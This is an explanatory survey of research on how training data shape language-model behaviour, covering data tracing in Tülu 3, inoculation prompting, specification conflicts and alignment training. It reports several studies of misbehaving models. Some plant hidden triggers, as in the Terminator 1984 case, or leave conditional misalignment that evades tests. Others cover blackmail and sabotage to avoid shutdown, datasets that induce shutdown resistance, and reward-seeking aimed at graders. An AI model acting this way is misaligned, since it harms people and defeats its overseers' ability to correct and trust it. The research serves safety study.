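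A model's behaviour may also depend more on context than its ordinary knowledge does. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) scored 12 models for brittleness on safety decisions and commonsense questions. The average was 32.4% for safety and 15.1% for common sense, and every model was more brittle on safety. Llama-3.1-8B had an unusually large gap, but the average gap without that model was still 13.9 points.

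### Tracing a habit to its training data

A developer who knows the cue can look for its source if the training data are available. Murray and colleagues did this for Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that the research institute Ai2 post-trained on about 940,000 published examples. Their second tool, TURF, starts from a bad reply, finds the 1,000 training replies with the most similar descriptions, and counts which features their prompts share.

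Tülu 3 tended to write code nobody had asked for when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. TURF found such vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those in a single coding dataset.

A mathematics dataset had a similar effect. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of its replies use sympy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it makes up the output when it imitates these replies. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The habit survived a later round of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which strengthens the model's own answers when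 they score well.

The format of a question can also suppress a model's useful habits. When 1,500 logic questions were laid out like data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training set, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, even though the layout included no instruction to answer briefly. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed. A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the test resembles one of the batches of data the model was trained on.

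These are correlations between the data and the behaviour, and Murray and colleagues tested one of them by retraining. About 250 of Tülu 3's examples ask questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the reply always denies the claim. The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. Two rules fit the 250 examples equally well: deny false claims about inventions, or deny every claim in this form. Qin and colleagues' ambiguous questions similarly fit more than one grammatical rule.

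Retraining with fewer false claims to deny, or more true claims to accept, made the models less likely to deny true claims, and they still rejected over 90% of the false ones. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 that teaches the model to push back against users. Leaving out that dataset also lowered the rate of wrong denials, so examples with quite different wording had contributed to them.

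### Traits tied to a fixed prompt

Developers sometimes add a cue on purpose, in a technique called inoculation prompting. Suppose the available examples teach a model both to answer in French, which the developer wants, and to be playful, which the developer doesn't want. The developer puts an instruction to be playful before every training example and removes it when the model goes into use. Because the instruction already makes a playful reply likely, training does less to make the model playful in general. The instruction doesn't make French more likely, so the model should still learn to answer in French.

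But a fixed prompt also comes before every French reply in training, so the rules "answer in French" and "answer in French after this prompt" predict those replies equally well. If the model learns the second rule, removing the prompt removes the French along with the playfulness. The technique then appears to have suppressed the unwanted trait, but it has made both traits partly depend on the training prompt.

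Irrelevant prompts can distinguish these explanations, because a fact about astronomy gives the model no reason to be playful. When Qwen2.5 models learned French and playfulness together from training prompts that contained a fixed irrelevant sentence, they showed less of what they had learned once the sentence was removed. Training with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. In most other pairings, rewording also restored more of the unwanted trait. Part of inoculation's benefit therefore comes from a mismatch between the training and test prompts, but the size of that part varies widely between experiments. In one pairing, Spanish and capital letters, however, irrelevant prompts helped both traits carry over to new questions.

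A trait that training has tied to a prompt, rather than removed, can return when a similar prompt appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of reducing the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow bad training. They found that common methods can leave the misbehaviour hidden until a trigger appears in the context, so a model that still has the problem would pass a test without the trigger.

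### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

Other training affects a model's behaviour beyond the kind of prompt it was trained on. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions on other topics as though it were still the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

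The bird data also fit two rules. The model could use old names for birds and stay modern otherwise, or it could answer everything like a nineteenth-century speaker. A commenter on the post suggests that pretraining favours the second, because the training text included many people from that century but hardly anyone who became old-fashioned only when naming birds.

A simple calculation shows why nothing in the bird data would correct this. Compare the two rules as a statistician would:

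odds after training = odds before × (probability of the data under the broad rule ÷ probability under the narrow rule)

Suppose the broad rule starts out 1,000 times as likely as the narrow one. Both rules give the bird names the same probability, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however many bird names the model trains on. Now suppose the model also trains on modern answers on other subjects, each with a probability of 0.9 under the narrow rule and 0.1 under the broad one. Each answer divides the odds by 9. After four, the odds are 1,000/6,561, or about 0.15, so the narrow rule is now more likely.

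Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, and the numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits several findings. One is the effect of adding true claims about inventions to Tülu 3's data. Another comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this to features in the model's activations that represent a misaligned persona. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it made the model misbehave less. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to ethics. Given Dubiński and colleagues' result, showing that such a reversal is complete would require tests in a range of contexts.

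If the starting odds matter, changing what a model reads before fine-tuning should change how it generalises. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their specification, a written statement of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

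The same reasoning may explain why the French replies remained tied to their prompt while the old-fashioned manner spread to subjects other than birds. An instruction at the start of a prompt often determines how the reply should sound, so a rule linking the two starts out much more plausible for the model than one linking birds to the telegraph. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

A broad rule learned in training can also include a cue that changes the model's behaviour. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the goals of the benevolent Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator instead. It had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from information about the films learned earlier.

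### How far do narrow lessons spread?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that even when bad training generalised broadly, models tended to give worse answers to test prompts closer to the training data. It used each model's activations from before the bad training to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. Over 12 combinations of models and data, the average rank correlation between this distance and a score for evil conduct after training was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. A test on distant prompts can therefore miss much of the effect.

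Distance helps to predict where a known problem will appear, but it is harder to foresee that a harmless-looking dataset will cause one. Anthropic discovered that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, according to Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Only a few dozen such datasets were known, so Ye and colleagues built a system to produce more. It searched for sets of about 150 prompts and replies that met three conditions:

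- Fine-tuning on the dataset makes a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, more common than before.
- The dataset reads like ordinary post-training data.
- A reader would not expect it to have that effect.

Language models judged all three. Separate, stronger models then rechecked the results, because a long search can find datasets that the first judges wrongly rate highly. The system produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets had the same effect on larger models and on models from other families.

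Ye and colleagues then showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to identify a behaviour that the data would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86% on the same datasets. The search had selected datasets with surprising effects, so people may do better on ordinary data. Still, the result shows that reading training data carefully is a weak safeguard. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, adds that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment than weaker ones.

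### When written principles conflict

Training examples can leave a rule open or tie it to a cue. Developers can also give a model conflicting principles. A specification may require the model to follow the user's instructions and to avoid misleading people, without settling what it should do when a manager asks for a one-paragraph, caveat-free promise to the board that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

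Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 410,000 requests of this kind from random pairs of values. They put them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible replies, from strongly against a value (0) to strongly in favour (6), and then placed every model's reply on the scale. The measure of disagreement is

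disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value

At 1.5 or above, at least two models differ by three points or more, for example because one strongly favours a value and another is neutral. In a subset of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of them.

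Disagreement between different companies' models is unsurprising, since the companies use different data and principles. The five OpenAI models make a better test because OpenAI trains them to follow the same published specification. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 requests from each group and had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (itself one of the five OpenAI models) judge whether each reply complied with the specification. They took the majority verdict and counted an ambiguous reply as a failure.

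| Requests | All five models comply | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most to their argument. If five models reply in very different ways, a clear specification should accept at least one of the replies. When it accepts none, the specification is probably at fault. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found principles that contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way. All five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

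The rates depend a lot on the judges, any two of whom agreed only about 70% of the time. If a single judge's objection counts as a failure, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that many of these disagreements came from different readings of the same principle, so the ambiguity the judges were meant to measure also affected their judgments. Requests on which the models disagree may also simply be harder.

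The study compares different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent. Claude models regularly put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok favoured efficiency. A model that regularly favours the same value is resolving the conflict consistently, even if its specification leaves that conflict unresolved. To find inconsistent behaviour, researchers would need to give one model the same dilemma in many wordings, or give the dilemma to several copies trained with different seeds.

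### Near-copies of the test, or reasons?

The obvious way to correct a model's bad behaviour in a situation is to train it on examples of good behaviour there. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, compared this with other approaches. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

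Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Nearly all its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the tests it used tools and acted on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap in its training was the main cause, and suggest that the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. It also behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

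They fine-tuned the model on several datasets and tested each version:

| Training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests with good conduct, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with replies that also reason about ethics, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

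Every example in the second row showed the AI declining to do wrong in a situation very like the tests, but training on these examples helped little. Adding reasons to the same kind of situation helped much more. The examples in the advice dataset resemble the tests far less, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, yet they achieved about the same result with a twenty-eighth of the data.

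Training on the advice dataset also gave the best results on a broader automated assessment of the model's conduct. Anthropic had instead trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test. Its rate of blackmail was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on near-copies can thus make a test less useful as a warning without removing the problem. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's model could complete the biographies it had trained on but failed when a question about the facts used another form.

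It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. Claude produced the advice dataset by drafting each reply and then rewriting it while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully explain why some of their methods work.

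They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models trained this way answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so what they had learned still depended partly on the name used in the question.

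OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and independent action, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the different results. Together, the results suggest that training a model on documents about good conduct can change its behaviour widely, but does not reliably do so.

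### Does variety favour good strategies?

Kutasov and colleagues also made their reinforcement learning more varied by adding descriptions of tools the model never needed and more complicated developer instructions, while keeping the users' requests the same. The model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests then improved faster. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it resembles the way varied examples help models learn facts and grammatical rules.

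However, variety favours whatever works across many situations, which may not be what the developer wants. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks during training, spread evenly over a number of environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward in 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but in only ten attempts if there are a thousand. A strategy that works everywhere can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. That strategy might be doing what the user asked, but it might also be working out what the grader will reward and producing that.

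*Physics of RL* studies the second possibility, called reward-seeking, in a simplified mathematical model. Its hypothesis is that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start of training, enough diversity lets it dominate by the end. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity this takes, and the amount required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

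Real training is messier, because strategies differ in how reliably they work and how easily a model learns them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could show whether variety is responsible in a particular run.

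The evidence from trained models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader wants one thing and another authority, such as its users, wants something else. In their experiments, reinforcement learning shifted a model towards what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and found no such shift. The two models' training differed in many ways besides variety, so comparing them doesn't test the hypothesis about variety.
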